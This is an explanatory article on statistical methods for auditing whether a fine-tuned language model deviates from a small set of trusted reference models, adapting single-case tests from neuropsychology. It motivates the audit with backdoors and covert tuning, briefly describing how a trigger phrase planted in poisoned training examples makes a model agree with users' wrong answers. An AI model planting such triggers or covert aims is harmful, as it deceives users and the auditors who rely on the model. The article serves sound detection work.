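# Statistical tests of whether one fine-tuned model differs from a group of trusted reference models

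## The question: different from one model, or unusual among clean models?

A language model is a program that produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Its output depends on its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts. Pretraining, the first and by far the most expensive stage, uses an enormous body of text and produces a base model. Most people who want a model for a particular job cannot afford pretraining, so they further train an existing base model on their own examples. "Fine-tune" refers to both this further training and the resulting model.

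Third parties fine-tune openly published models and upload the results to public hubs, as *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) describes, and other people then build them into products. Someone may have trained in a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger. Khilar (2026) gives a small example in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*. A model learns to answer questions about capital cities correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer. On a fraction of the training examples, the attacker puts the phrase "Quartz ledger:" before the question and rewrites the target so that the model agrees with the user. The finished model answers normally until somebody types the phrase. The vocabulary has about fifty thousand tokens and the trigger is several tokens long, so nobody will find it by guessing.

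In covert tuning, somebody trains the model towards an undisclosed aim, such as slanting its answers about politics or making it less likely to refuse dangerous requests. The effect needs no trigger and is present in every conversation, though it may be too small for any single user to notice.

An auditor who receives such a model, the suspect, can usually compare it only with a handful of reference models, which are fine-tunes the auditor trusts to be clean, and perhaps with the base model. The auditor in Khilar's set-up has five reference models. The references matter as a sample from the reference population, meaning all the clean models somebody could have produced in the same way. The auditor wants to know whether the suspect differs from the references by more than they differ from each other.

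### Why clean models differ, and what to measure

A fine-tune's training recipe is its settings, such as the data, the number of steps and the learning rate (how far each step moves the weights). Many recipes leave the base weights unchanged and train an adapter, a small file of changes that the user adds to the base model. In LoRA, the usual method, the change to a weight matrix W is the product of two thin matrices B and A, so the tuned matrix is W + BA. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns and the adapter has rank 16 (the width of the thin matrices), the adapter stores about 131,000 numbers for that matrix, compared with 16.8 million in W.

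Running the same recipe twice produces different models because the training software makes random choices, which are set by a number called the seed. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) notes that the seed affects both the order in which training examples arrive and the starting values of the parameters. It also explains that reference models are scarce because fine-tuning a large model takes so much computing time that researchers seldom repeat it with several seeds.

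An auditor can examine a model's outputs, the text it returns in response to a set of prompts. With access to the model's internals, the auditor can also record activations, the intermediate numbers the model computes while processing a prompt. The auditor can inspect the weights without running the model. Khilar subtracts a weight matrix of a trusted model from the matching matrix of the suspect. If the trusted model is the base, the difference, ΔW = W − W_ref, is the change fine-tuning made to that matrix.

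All of these give far more numbers than a comparison with five references can use, so the tests first reduce each model to one score. The score might be the percentage of prompts that the model answers in a certain way, the average distance between its activations and those of the base model, or the size of ΔW. The choice of score limits what the tests can detect. For example, a well-made backdoor doesn't change the percentage on ordinary prompts, so no test applied to that percentage will detect it.

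In an invented example, an auditor runs each model on a battery of 10,000 prompts and marks each answer as a pass or a fail. Five reference models pass on 60, 62, 63, 64 and 66 percent of the prompts. The suspect passes on 69 percent, three points above the highest reference.

### Two null hypotheses

A statistical test starts from a null hypothesis, the default explanation that the auditor keeps unless the data make it hard to believe. The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. The auditor picks a threshold beforehand, often 5 percent, and rejects the null hypothesis when the p-value falls below it. In an audit, the test's false-positive rate is the share of clean models it flags, and its power is the share of deviating models it flags.

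In an identity test, the null hypothesis is that two models produce the same outputs. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) applies this to a commercial service that may have replaced the model behind its interface. Its null hypothesis is that the reference and the candidate can return the same set of tokens to a prompt, so a single token that only one of them can return is enough to reject it. This is the right test for a customer who has paid for a particular model.

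Suppose the auditor applies an identity test to the invented example and compares the suspect with the nearest reference. The standard calculation divides the gap between two pass rates by its sampling error, the amount by which the gap would typically vary if the auditor drew a fresh set of prompts:

z = (p₁ − p₂) / √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n]

With rates of 0.69 and 0.66 on 10,000 prompts per model, the gap is 0.03 and its standard error is 0.0066, so z is about 4.5 and the p-value is below one in 100,000. An auditor who relied on this test alone would confidently report that the model deviates.

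The same formula gives a z of about 8.8 for the two clean references at 60 and 66 percent, so by this measure the evidence that one trusted model differs from another is much stronger than the evidence against the suspect. Of the ten possible pairs of the five references, eight differ significantly at the 5 percent threshold. The models in each of the other two pairs are one percentage point apart, and they would also differ significantly with 40,000 prompts per model.

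The arithmetic is correct, but the null hypothesis was false before anyone collected data. Two fine-tunes with different weights will practically never have exactly the same pass rate, and the sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of prompts, so an identity test always rejects with enough prompts. Even two models with the same overall score may not be identical. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) collects 1,707 comparisons between a model and a version compressed to save memory, which is supposed to leave behaviour unchanged. In 145 comparisons the two versions had the same accuracy, but in 128 of those they got different items right. Separately trained models are even easier to tell apart. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) reports that, among many small models given the same safety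 training, a few dozen prompts nearly always revealed which pretraining run a model came from.

A more sensitive test makes the problem worse. In practice all six models would answer the same 10,000 prompts, which allows a paired test that uses only the prompts where two models disagree. If each pair disagrees on 20 percent of prompts, z rises to 6.7 for the suspect against the nearest reference and to 13.5 for the two clean models.

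The identity test could be changed to ignore small gaps, but the auditor would still need the whole reference group to decide which gaps are small. There is good precedent for ignoring them. The American Statistical Association warned in its 2016 statement on p-values, summarised in *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, that a statistically significant result need not be an important one. Singh proposes that anyone who calls a compressed model equivalent to its original should declare a margin, say two points, and then show that the difference is smaller than that. Failing to detect a difference does not count, since a small enough evaluation detects nothing. Declaring a margin works for compression because the original model is the standard, but a fine-tune under audit has no such original. A margin of two points would flag the clean pair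 at 60 and 66 along with the suspect. To choose a sensible margin, the auditor has to know how far apart clean models normally lie.

The null hypothesis of a membership test is that the suspect came from the reference population. The test compares the suspect's distance from the reference mean with the spread of the references, usually measured by the standard deviation, which is roughly the typical distance of a value from the mean. The five references have a mean of 63. Their squared distances from it are 9, 1, 0, 1 and 9, which add up to 20. Dividing by four (one less than the number of models) gives 5, and the square root is 2.24 points. The suspect is 6 points above the mean, or 2.7 standard deviations, which is unusual but much less extreme than z = 4.5 suggested.

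Most membership tests assume exchangeability, which means that a clean suspect is equally likely to take any rank among the references. With five references, a clean suspect has a one in six chance of taking each rank. This assumption can fail if the suspect and the references were made differently. If the auditor trained the references on medical questions and the suspect's maker used legal ones, the suspect may rank first every time even if it is clean. So a rejection means that the suspect is unusual among clean models made the way the references were, which does not on its own mean that it has a backdoor.

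### Fifty thousand answers, five models

Testing whether a model belongs with the clean models, rather than whether it matches one of them, also changes the unit of observation from the answer to the model. The five references have produced 50,000 answers in total, but they provide only five data points for estimating how much clean models vary.

Biologists call this mistake pseudoreplication. *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies* describes an experiment with one treated rat and one untreated rat, in which the researcher counts synapses on 100 brain cells from each. A test that treats these as 200 independent observations is wrong, because nobody can separate the effect of the treatment from the ordinary difference between two rats. *Experimental Designs for Preclinical Neuroscience Experiments* defines the experimental unit as the smallest thing that can receive a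 treatment independently, and the observational unit as the thing one measures. In a model audit, the training run corresponds to the rat and the prompts to the cells. The error is common even where the rules are clear. Lazic, Clarke-Williams and Munafò (2018), in *What exactly is ‘N’ in cell culture and animal experiments?*, surveyed animal studies that treated parents and measured offspring, and found that 46 percent had pseudoreplication and only 22 percent had replicated the correct unit.

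Testing with the wrong unit can make chance differences look significant. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Concentrated Causal Influence, Distributed Diagnostic Information*, had audio-language models judge from speech whether a speaker was cognitively impaired. To find out whether a small set of neurons controls the judgement, they switched off a chosen set (a mask) and compared the effect with that of 20 random masks, each with the same number of neurons in every layer. As a check, they also ran an item-level test, with recordings as the unit, comparing each random mask with the other random ones. These masks differed only by chance, yet the test declared 75 to 95 percent of them significant. The models' computations involve no randomness, so any two masks produce slightly different results on the same recordings, and an item-level test detects those differences. Zhao and colleagues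 therefore used the mask as the unit and compared each chosen mask with the spread of its 20 random ones.

The same thing happens with the five references in the invented example. If we compare each one with the average of the other four, using prompts as the unit of analysis, all but the model at 63 percent differ significantly.

How much the choice of unit matters depends on the relative size of two kinds of noise. *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes evaluation noise from training noise. Evaluation noise comes from the sample of prompts, random choices during text generation and the judging of answers, while training noise comes mainly from the seed. More prompts reduce only the evaluation noise. In the invented example, sampling 10,000 prompts gives each score a standard error of about 0.48 points, which accounts for less than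 a twentieth of the variance among the references. With 100,000 prompts per model, the standard deviation among the references would fall from 2.24 to about 2.19.

Real fine-tunes can show training noise on this scale. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned large models to reason in Greek and spent weeks interpreting small differences in accuracy between models trained on different versions of their data. Then they trained one configuration three times, changing only the seed, which set the adapter's starting values and the order of the data. The three models scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 percent on the same 1,000 questions, a standard deviation of 4.4 points. They put the variation between training runs at roughly twice the usual sampling error for a benchmark of that size, which was ±3.4 points. Five conclusions they had already written down no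 longer held.

With only three runs, the 95 percent interval for that standard deviation is wide, from 2.3 to 27.7 points. Two of the runs scored almost the same and the third scored far lower, which looks more like an occasional failure than an even scatter. Other scores from the same three models hardly varied. The typical length of the reasoning, for example, stayed between 132 and 152 words. So how much a fine-tuned model varies with its seed depends on the score and the training recipe.

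Safety scores also vary with the seed. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, trained five models in each of several set-ups, changing only the seed, and measured the share of 440 unsafe requests that each model fulfilled. In the most extreme set-up, the share ranged from 0.73 to 0.82 across the five models. An identity test on the lowest and highest models, with prompts as the unit, would give a z of about 3.2, although nobody had tampered with either. Some of that gap comes from picking the extremes. In *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026), a competition entry built from adapters, a small increase in training data produced a score change that was statistically significant across test items, but the difference disappeared when the entrants retrained with fresh seeds.

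*General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) treats one training run from one seed as its unit of replication, and the snapshots saved during that run as repeated measurements of it. An auditor should likewise count five snapshots from a single run as one reference model.

The references also have to share the suspect's recipe as closely as possible, because the spread among models depends on the recipe. *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models* (2026) reports accuracy on trivia questions for two recipes, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points over three seeds of the first and 1.6 points over four seeds of the second. An auditor who used references from the first recipe to judge a clean model from the second would flag it for differences that are normal for its own recipe.

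Five reference models, even well-matched ones, give only a rough estimate of how much clean models' scores vary. If clean scores follow a normal distribution, the 95 percent interval for the true standard deviation in the invented example runs from about 1.3 to 6.4 points, so the suspect's 6-point lead could be more than four standard deviations or less than one. The single-case t-test, which John Crawford and David Howell devised for comparing one patient with a small control sample, accounts for this uncertainty.

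## Theory: tests that assume normally distributed scores

Neuropsychologists often must decide whether one patient's score is abnormal when they have only a few healthy people for comparison. For a long time, many converted the patient's score to a z-score, its distance from the healthy mean in standard deviations, and looked up how often a normal distribution produces a value at least that far from its mean. In the invented example, with a reference mean of 63 and a standard deviation of 2.24, the suspect's z-score is 2.68. Under a normal distribution, values at least that far from the mean, in either direction, occur 0.7 percent of the time, so an auditor using this method would flag the suspect.

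The calculation would be right if 63 and 2.24 were the true mean and standard deviation of all clean models, but both are estimates from five models. Rittmo and McIntosh explain in *The R package singcar*, which describes free software for tests on single cases, that a small sample underestimates the variance more often than it overestimates it. An underestimate inflates z, which can make an ordinary clean model look extraordinary. With five normally distributed scores, the sample standard deviation falls below the true one 59 percent of the time, and below half of it 9 percent of the time.

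### The single-case t-test

Crawford and Howell proposed a correction for neuropsychology in 1998. As Rittmo and McIntosh note, the formula was already in a 1981 biology textbook by Sokal and Rohlf:

t = (x − m) / (s √[(n + 1)/n])

Here x is the suspect's score, m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the reference scores, and n is the number of references. The auditor compares t with Student's t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. This distribution is bell-shaped like the normal distribution but has heavier tails, which get heavier as the degrees of freedom fall.

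To derive the formula, suppose that clean scores follow a normal distribution with an unknown mean μ and standard deviation σ, and that the suspect and the references are independent draws from it. The gap x − m varies for two reasons. The suspect's own score varies around μ with variance σ². The reference mean also misses μ, with variance σ²/n, since averaging n independent scores divides their variance by n. Variances of independent quantities add up, so the gap has variance

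σ² + σ²/n = σ² (n + 1)/n.

The square-root factor therefore comes from estimating the mean. If the auditor knew σ, dividing the gap by σ√[(n + 1)/n] would give a standard normal variable, and the auditor could use a normal table.

The auditor knows s but not σ. For normal scores, s is independent of m, and (n − 1)s²/σ² follows a chi-squared distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom (the distribution of a sum of n − 1 squared independent standard normal variables). Replacing σ with s therefore divides a standard normal variable by s/σ, the square root of an independent chi-squared variable over its degrees of freedom. The result follows Student's t distribution by definition, and the auditor can compute it without knowing σ because σ cancels.

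With five references, the factor is √1.2, or 1.095, and the denominator is 2.24 × 1.095 = 2.45. The suspect's t is 6/2.45, which is also 2.45. With four degrees of freedom, the two-sided p-value is 0.07, ten times the 0.007 from the z-score, so the suspect's difference from the references is not significant at the 5 percent threshold.

Some code leaves out the square-root factor, so it is safer to take the formula from the papers. Leaving it out would change the p-value from 0.07 to 0.055, and a nominal 5 percent test would flag 6.4 percent of clean models. With five references, most of the correction comes from the t distribution rather than this factor.

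A much worse mistake is to run an ordinary one-sample t-test, which most statistical software offers, with the suspect's score as the value to test against. CBU statistics Wiki's *Comparing a single (patient) score to controls* points out that this treats the patient's score as a constant with no variance. The test then checks whether the clean population's mean could be 69, and divides the gap by s/√n instead of s√[(n + 1)/n]. In the example, t becomes 6.0 and the p-value 0.004, so the evidence looks even stronger than with the z-score. With five references and a nominal 5 percent threshold, this test flags 32 percent of clean models.

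Researchers have published mistakes of this kind. Crawford and Garthwaite (2012), in *Single case research in neuropsychology*, examined five methods based on the t distribution that neuropsychologists had used to compare a case with controls. Three were the same test under different names, and its false-positive rate was even higher than that of the z-score. The other two, Crawford and Howell's test and a prediction interval, were also equivalent to each other and kept the false-positive rate at the intended level.

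A prediction interval is a range that should contain the next observation with a stated probability. Rearranging the formula for t gives it directly:

m ± t* s √[(n + 1)/n]

where t* is the value that Student's t exceeds, in either direction, 5 percent of the time. For four degrees of freedom t* is 2.78, so the interval is 63 ± 6.8, or 56.2 to 69.8 percent. The suspect's 69 lies just inside. The auditor can work this out before seeing the suspect at all, and it is probably the easiest way to explain the result to somebody who doesn't know any statistics: given these five references, one more clean model could plausibly score anywhere from 56 to 70.

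Unlike most p-values, the p-value here also estimates the share of the reference population with a more extreme score than the suspect's. Rittmo and McIntosh give a short proof. If somebody makes one more clean model with score Y and the auditor computes its t from the same references, that t follows the t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. The probability that it exceeds the suspect's t of 2.45 is therefore the area of the distribution beyond 2.45, which is the one-sided p-value. The auditor can estimate that about 3.5 percent of clean models would score above 69, and that about 7 percent would lie at least as far from the mean in either direction. The 7 percent is not the probability that the suspect is clean, which also depends on how common tampered models are among those in circulation and on how tampered models score.

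Neuropsychologists often use the one-sided version because they expect brain damage to lower a score. A one-sided test at 5 percent would flag the hypothetical suspect model. An auditor is justified in using it only if they declared, before seeing the score, that deviations in the other direction don't matter. Covert tuning could raise or lower a pass rate, so the two-sided test is the sensible default.

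Mycroft, Mitchell and Kay objected to Crawford and Howell's test in 2002 and proposed a modified analysis of variance, whose null hypothesis concerns a hypothetical population of patients as well as the controls. *Inferential methods for comparing a single case with a control sample* (2004) replies that Crawford and Howell's null hypothesis is only that the patient is an observation from the control population. This reply seems right for an audit, because attackers can tamper with a model in many ways, and an auditor with one suspect model has no basis for describing the population of tampered models it might belong to.

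### The cost of few references

If the scores are normally distributed, the single-case t-test keeps its nominal false-positive rate with as few as two references. With fewer references, however, a suspect model must deviate further from the reference mean to be flagged. The table shows how often two common rules of thumb flag clean models, and how many sample standard deviations from the reference mean a suspect must be for a correct two-sided test to flag it.

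| References | Clean models flagged by a 1.96-SD rule | Clean models flagged by a 3-SD rule | Distance needed, 5% test | Distance needed, 1% test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 23% | 12% | 4.97 | 11.46 |
| 5 | 15% | 5% | 3.04 | 5.04 |
| 10 | 9% | 2% | 2.37 | 3.41 |
| 20 | 7% | 0.9% | 2.14 | 2.93 |
| 50 | 6% | 0.5% | 2.03 | 2.71 |

If the true mean and standard deviation were known, the 1.96-SD rule would flag 5 percent of clean models and the 3-SD rule would flag 0.27 percent. When both are estimated from five references, the 3-SD rule flags about 5 percent of clean models, although engineers often treat three standard deviations as a very cautious limit.

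The first few extra references help the most. Going from three to five lowers the distance needed to reject in a 5 percent test by almost two standard deviations, while going from twenty to fifty lowers it by only about 0.1 standard deviations. Extra references help more when the threshold is stricter. An auditor who screens hundreds of models will probably want a false-positive rate of 1 percent or less, and at 1 percent, going from five references to ten still lowers the distance by 1.6 standard deviations.

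A test with only three reference models can miss large differences. Kirouane and Petrocheilos trained three Greek-reasoning models with different seeds, and the models' scores have a mean of 73.8 percent and a standard deviation of 4.4 points. The 95 percent prediction interval for a fourth model runs from about 52 to 96 percent, so a suspect model tuned on the same recipe could have lost twenty points of accuracy to tampering and still pass.

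The derivation also requires the suspect's score to have the same variance as each reference score. The variances will differ if the auditor runs the references on 10,000 prompts but, to save money, runs the suspect on only 200. A pass rate near 69 percent measured on 200 prompts has a standard error of about 3.3 points, which is larger than the whole spread among the references, so the test would flag the suspect because of measurement noise.

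Nobody appears to have published work that applies the single-case t-test to language models. The closest study is *Visual Language Models show widespread visual deficits on neuropsychological tests* (2025), which gave models that process both images and text 51 tests of vision. Published human norms existed for 24 of the tests, and the researchers collected norms for the other 27 in an online experiment with 60 people. They adopted the clinical convention that a patient is impaired if the score is more than two standard deviations below the healthy mean.

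For norms from 60 people the convention does little harm, since it would flag about 2.6 percent of healthy people instead of the intended 2.3 percent. With five controls it would flag 7 percent. The comparison there was also between models and people, so it doesn't show how much one clean model differs from another.

### How unusual, and how sure

A p-value combines the size of a deviation with the amount of data behind it. To report the size alone, single-case researchers use z_CC, where the subscript stands for "case-controls":

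z_CC = (x − m)/s

This is the earlier z-score, 2.68 for the suspect. It is a poor test statistic when there are few references, but it reasonably describes how far a score lies from their mean. *Recovery from Adolescent Anorexia Nervosa and Associations with Diurnal Patterns* (Oskis, Loveday and colleagues, 2012) reports both z_CC and t. The study compared the stress hormones of a 16-year-old patient with those of 15 healthy girls. Her cortisol after waking was 63.19 nanomoles per litre, against a mean of 36.37 and a standard deviation of 10.70 in the controls. Her z_CC was therefore 2.51, and dividing it by √(16/15) gives a t of 2.43. A year later, when she had recovered, her z_CC was 0.82.

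The auditor also needs to know how precise the estimate is. If the suspect is a fixed distance from the true mean, z_CC multiplied by √n follows a non-central t distribution, a version of the t distribution shifted by an amount that depends on that distance. A computer searches for the largest and smallest shifts that are compatible with the observed value and divides them by √n to get the limits for z_CC. (Rittmo and McIntosh print n instead of √n in this last step, but the figures in their worked example fit only √n.)

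The suspect's 95 percent interval runs from about 0.7 to 4.7 standard deviations. At the lower limit, about a quarter of clean models would score higher than the suspect, and at the upper limit, about two in a million would. Five references are therefore too few to distinguish an ordinary model from one that almost certainly came from a different population. Reporting only "p = 0.07" would leave out this uncertainty.

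In Crawford and Garthwaite, in *Comparison of a single case to a control or normative sample*, the same problem gets a Bayesian treatment. Bayesian statistics describes what one knows about an unknown quantity by a probability distribution, which starts as a prior and which the data then update. The Bayesian Test of Deficit starts from a prior that favours no particular mean or variance. Rittmo and McIntosh set out the procedure, which a computer repeats thousands of times:

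1. Draw a number ψ from the chi-squared distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom, and take (n − 1)s²/ψ as the variance σ² of clean scores.
2. Draw a mean μ from a normal distribution centred on m with variance σ²/n.
3. Calculate the share of a normal population with that μ and σ that would score beyond the suspect.

In the invented example, (n − 1)s² is 20. If the computer draws ψ = 2, the variance is 10 and σ is 3.16. If it then draws a mean of 63.7, the suspect is 1.68 standard deviations above that mean, and 4.7 percent of clean models would score higher. Another round might give ψ = 6 and a mean of 62.6. The suspect is then 3.5 standard deviations above the mean, and about 0.02 percent of clean models would score higher. The average of these percentages over many rounds is 3.5 percent, the same as the one-sided p-value from the t-test. The middle 95 percent of the rounds gives the same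 interval for z_CC as the non-central t distribution.

The agreement is reassuring, but it also means the Bayesian test is no more informative than the t-test with five references. An informative prior, for example one based on earlier measurements of how much similar fine-tunes vary, could narrow the interval. The auditor would then have to justify assuming that the earlier fine-tunes resemble the current ones.

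*Neurophysiological Profiles in a Family with Multiple SHANK3-Related Phelan–McDermid Syndrome Cases* (Neklyudova, Lind and colleagues, 2026) used both versions on three sisters, two of whom have a rare developmental disorder. The study measured how closely each sister's brain waves followed a series of clicks and compared her with ten people of about her age. At 40 clicks per second, the younger affected sister had a standardised score of −1.83, with a 95 percent interval from −2.86 to −0.78. Her score was below that of an estimated 94 percent of the population, with limits of 78 and 99.8 percent.

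Neklyudova and colleagues report a p-value of 0.04 for her and call the result significant. But the p-value and the estimated share are the same quantity, so 94 percent should correspond to a p-value of about 0.06. A score of −1.83 with ten controls gives 0.057 on a one-sided test, so the finding probably falls just short of the 5 percent threshold. The older sister's score of −1.16 was not significant either, which the researchers attribute to the small control group.

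### Adjusting for known differences

Each sister had her own ten controls because the brain's response to the clicks changes with age. An auditor has the same problem when the references differ from the suspect in some known way, such as the number of training steps. A known characteristic that a test takes into account is called a covariate. The extended Bayesian test first fits a regression, an equation that predicts the reference scores from the covariate. It then compares the suspect's score with the score predicted for a clean model with the same covariate value, such as 3,000 training steps.

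The method lets an auditor use references that match the suspect imperfectly, and reuse one set of references for several suspects. Each covariate uses up one degree of freedom. With five references and one covariate, three degrees of freedom remain, and the distance from the fitted line at which a suspect is flagged in a 5 percent test rises from 3.0 to 3.5 standard deviations of the scores around that line. With three covariates, one degree of freedom remains and the distance is almost 14 standard deviations. These figures apply to a suspect whose covariates equal the references' average, and the required distance grows as the suspect's covariates move away from that average. The number of references must exceed the number of covariates by at least two, so five references allow at most three covariates.

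Rittmo and McIntosh relay a rule of thumb that a covariate should be included only if its correlation with the score is above 0.3 among the controls. Their example of the patient DF shows why. DF has brain damage that affects her recognition of shapes, and she seemed to have a weakened form of an illusion in which the smaller of two equally heavy objects feels heavier. Against 28 controls, her one-sided p-value was 0.048. Adding age, which was only weakly correlated with the illusion, raised it to 0.052. The two p-values are about equally credible, but trying both and reporting the smaller would be cheating, so an auditor should choose the covariates before scoring the suspect model.

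The references' covariate values should lie on both sides of the suspect's, since otherwise the comparison depends on extending the line beyond the data. The method also assumes that the spread around the line is the same at every covariate value. The two recipes in *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models* violate this assumption badly, with standard deviations of 0.1 and 1.6 points. Adding the recipe as a covariate would correct the expected score but leave the expected spread wrong for both recipes.

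### Testing the gap between two scores

The tests described so far use one score per model. Single-case researchers also have tests for the difference between two scores of one individual, which they developed to find out whether brain damage has harmed one ability more than another. An auditor with a candidate trigger phrase can use the model's pass rates on the same prompts with and without the phrase as the two scores.

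When both scores are on the same scale, the test needs no new theory. The auditor subtracts one score from the other for every model and applies the single-case t-test to the differences. In the formula, s becomes the standard deviation of the differences:

s_d = √(s₁² + s₂² − 2 r s₁ s₂)

where s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the two scores among the references and r is the correlation between them. Neuropsychologists call this the unstandardised difference test.

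Suppose the auditor in the invented example adds a suspicious phrase to all 10,000 prompts. The references, which scored 60, 62, 63, 64 and 66 percent without it, now score 60.4, 61.7, 63.2, 63.8 and 66.4. The suspect drops from 69 to 66. By itself, the suspect's new score is unremarkable, because the references now average 63.1 and the single-case t-test gives a p-value of 0.31. The suspect also passed the test without the phrase, with a p-value of 0.07.

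The differences give a clearer answer. Among the references they are 0.4, −0.3, 0.2, −0.2 and 0.4 points, with a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.33. The suspect's difference is −3, so

t = (−3 − 0.1) / (0.33 × 1.095) = −8.5

and the two-sided p-value is about 0.001. The gap is so much more informative because whatever makes one clean model generally better than another affects both of its scores. The correlation r among the references is 0.99, and subtraction removes nearly all of the variation between them. Each model in effect serves as its own control.

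Pishnamazi, Tafakhori and colleagues (2016) used a closely related test on a person in *Attentional bias towards and away from fearful faces*. Their patient, SF, was a 14-year-old with damage to both amygdalae, brain structures that respond to threats. She and ten healthy girls saw a fearful and a neutral face side by side. A shape then replaced one of the faces, and they identified it as fast as possible. When the faces had been visible for a tenth of a second, SF was faster if the shape replaced the fearful one. The test on her reaction times in the two conditions gave t = 3.31, with a p-value of 0.027 after correction for three comparisons. One person doing the same task under two conditions is a good parallel to a model answering the same prompts with and without a phrase.

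The auditor must standardise two scores on different scales, such as a pass rate and an average answer length, before subtracting them. With few controls, this complicates the test because dividing each score by its own estimated standard deviation produces two correlated t variables, whose difference does not follow a t distribution. Crawford and Garthwaite's revised standardised difference test uses an approximation that keeps the false-positive rate close to 5 percent even with five controls.

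The approximation becomes unreliable for individuals who are extreme on both scores. Rittmo and McIntosh report that the false-positive rate reaches nearly 35 percent for a case eight standard deviations from the mean on both scores, with no real difference between them. A heavily tuned but harmless model could easily have scores this extreme. Rittmo and McIntosh recommend a Bayesian version instead, which samples the two variances and the correlation together and controls the false-positive rate better in such cases. If the scores share a scale, simple subtraction is enough. The University of Aberdeen's *Bayesian Single-Case Methods* states that the Bayesian test and subtraction then converge on the same answer.

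A significant gap means the phrase affects the suspect more than clean models. The phrase might still be innocent and have appeared often in the suspect's training data. The auditor also needs to have the phrase already, and searching through many candidates means running many tests.

### Many measures at once

Auditors usually test more than one score. With 50 independent measures, each tested at 5 percent, a clean model has a 92 percent chance of failing at least one. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. With 50 measures, a model fails a test only if the p-value is 0.001 or lower. This keeps the chance of any false alarm to at most 5 percent, whether or not the measures are independent.

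The correction has a smaller effect when there are many references. If the auditor knew the true mean and standard deviation, the distance needed would rise from 1.96 to 3.29 standard deviations. With five references it rises from 3.0 to 9.4, because the heavy tails of the t distribution make very small p-values hard to reach. In the example, 9.4 standard deviations is 21 points, so the suspect's pass rate would have to be above 84 percent or below 42 percent to stand out. The distance needed would be 5.0 standard deviations with ten references and 4.0 with twenty.

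Brain researchers accept such thresholds when they expect very large effects. In *Alien Hand, Restless Brain*, Ridley, Beltramone and colleagues (2016) studied a man whose right hand acted against his will. They divided his brain into 84 regions and measured how closely the activity in each pair of regions rose and fell together. This gave 3,486 connections, and they used the single-case t-test to compare each one with the same connection in 16 controls. The corrected threshold was a p-value of 0.0000143, which with 16 controls requires a deviation of about 6.5 standard deviations from the controls' mean. Thirteen connections passed, with absolute t values between 6.4 and 14.1. One connection passed at a second scan, after he had recovered.

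With five controls, the same threshold would have required a difference of about 28 standard deviations, and perhaps none of the thirteen would have passed. Ridley and colleagues also used the p-values to estimate how unusual each connection was, and drew a map of the whole brain from them. An auditor could map a model's layers in the same way to decide where to look next, without claiming that any single layer is significant.

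Geneticists use the test on even more measures. *A statistical method for single sample analysis of HumanMethylation450 array data* applies it to chemical marks at sites across the genome, one patient at a time. It compares each patient with 50 controls from the same laboratory batch, because batches differ for technical reasons. The same precautions also apply to models, where the test should use many reference models that share a training recipe with the model being tested.

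The difference test handles multiple comparisons better because the references vary so little. In the invented example, an auditor who tries 1,000 candidate phrases needs a p-value of 0.00005 for each. This requires a gap of about 20 standard deviations, or 6.7 points with a standard deviation of 0.33 points. The 3-point drop would no longer be significant, but a trigger that changed one answer in ten in the same direction would be. Such a high threshold depends on the extreme tails of the normal distribution, and five references are too few to check those tails, so simulation is needed to see how the test behaves when scores are not normally distributed.

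Bonferroni treats every measure separately and ignores the pattern among them. Suppose that accuracy and answer length always rise together in clean models. A suspect with high accuracy and short answers could be normal on each measure and still be a very odd combination. Hotelling's T-squared, the multivariate version of the t-test, takes this into account. For a new observation it is

T² = [n/(n + 1)] (x − m)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x − m)

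where x and m are now lists of k scores, and S is the covariance matrix of the references, a k-by-k table that holds the variance of each measure and the covariance of each pair. Multiplying by its inverse S⁻¹ rescales the distance in every direction by how much the references vary in that direction. With k = 1 the formula reduces to the square of the single-case t. If clean scores are jointly normal, T² multiplied by (n − k)/[k(n − 1)] follows an F distribution with k and n − k degrees of freedom, which gives the p-value.

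The term n − k raises the threshold sharply as the number of measures, k, approaches the number of references, n. With five references, a test at the 5 percent level flags a new model only if its distance from their mean exceeds 3.0 standard deviations for one measure, 5.5 for two, 11.7 for three and 66 for four. With five or more measures, the test can't be computed because S has no inverse. Once their mean is subtracted, five points vary in at most four independent directions, just as three points always lie in a plane, so there is at least one direction in which the references don't vary at all. Any new model, clean or not, will differ from the references at least slightly in that direction, and dividing that difference by a standard deviation of zero gives an infinite distance.

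Software can hide the problem by substituting a pseudo-inverse, which skips the directions with zero variance. The resulting statistic measures the suspect only along the few directions in which the references varied, and a new kind of deviation is quite likely to lie outside those directions. The F distribution also doesn't apply to this statistic.

An auditor with five references and 50 measures does better to combine the measures into one score before testing, for example by averaging them with fixed weights. The single-case t-test then applies with its full four degrees of freedom and a threshold of 3.0 standard deviations. The auditor has to choose the weights without using the suspect's scores, for example by using earlier models with planted backdoors, because the auditor could find weights that make any model look extreme, even a clean one.

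## Theory: tests that use only ranks

A rank test does without the normal distribution that the single-case t-test assumes. It ignores how far the suspect lies from the references and only counts how many of them score at least as high:

p = (1 + number of references scoring at least as high as the suspect) / (1 + number of references)

In the invented example no reference reaches the suspect's 69 percent, so p = 1/6, or about 0.17.

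The test assumes only that the scores are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them among the models does not change their joint distribution (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024, *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*). Independent draws from one population meet this condition, but scores can also meet it without being independent. For example, if all six models descend from a base model with an odd habit, the habit may raise all six scores together. The test still works, because the habit is no more likely to raise one model's score than another's.

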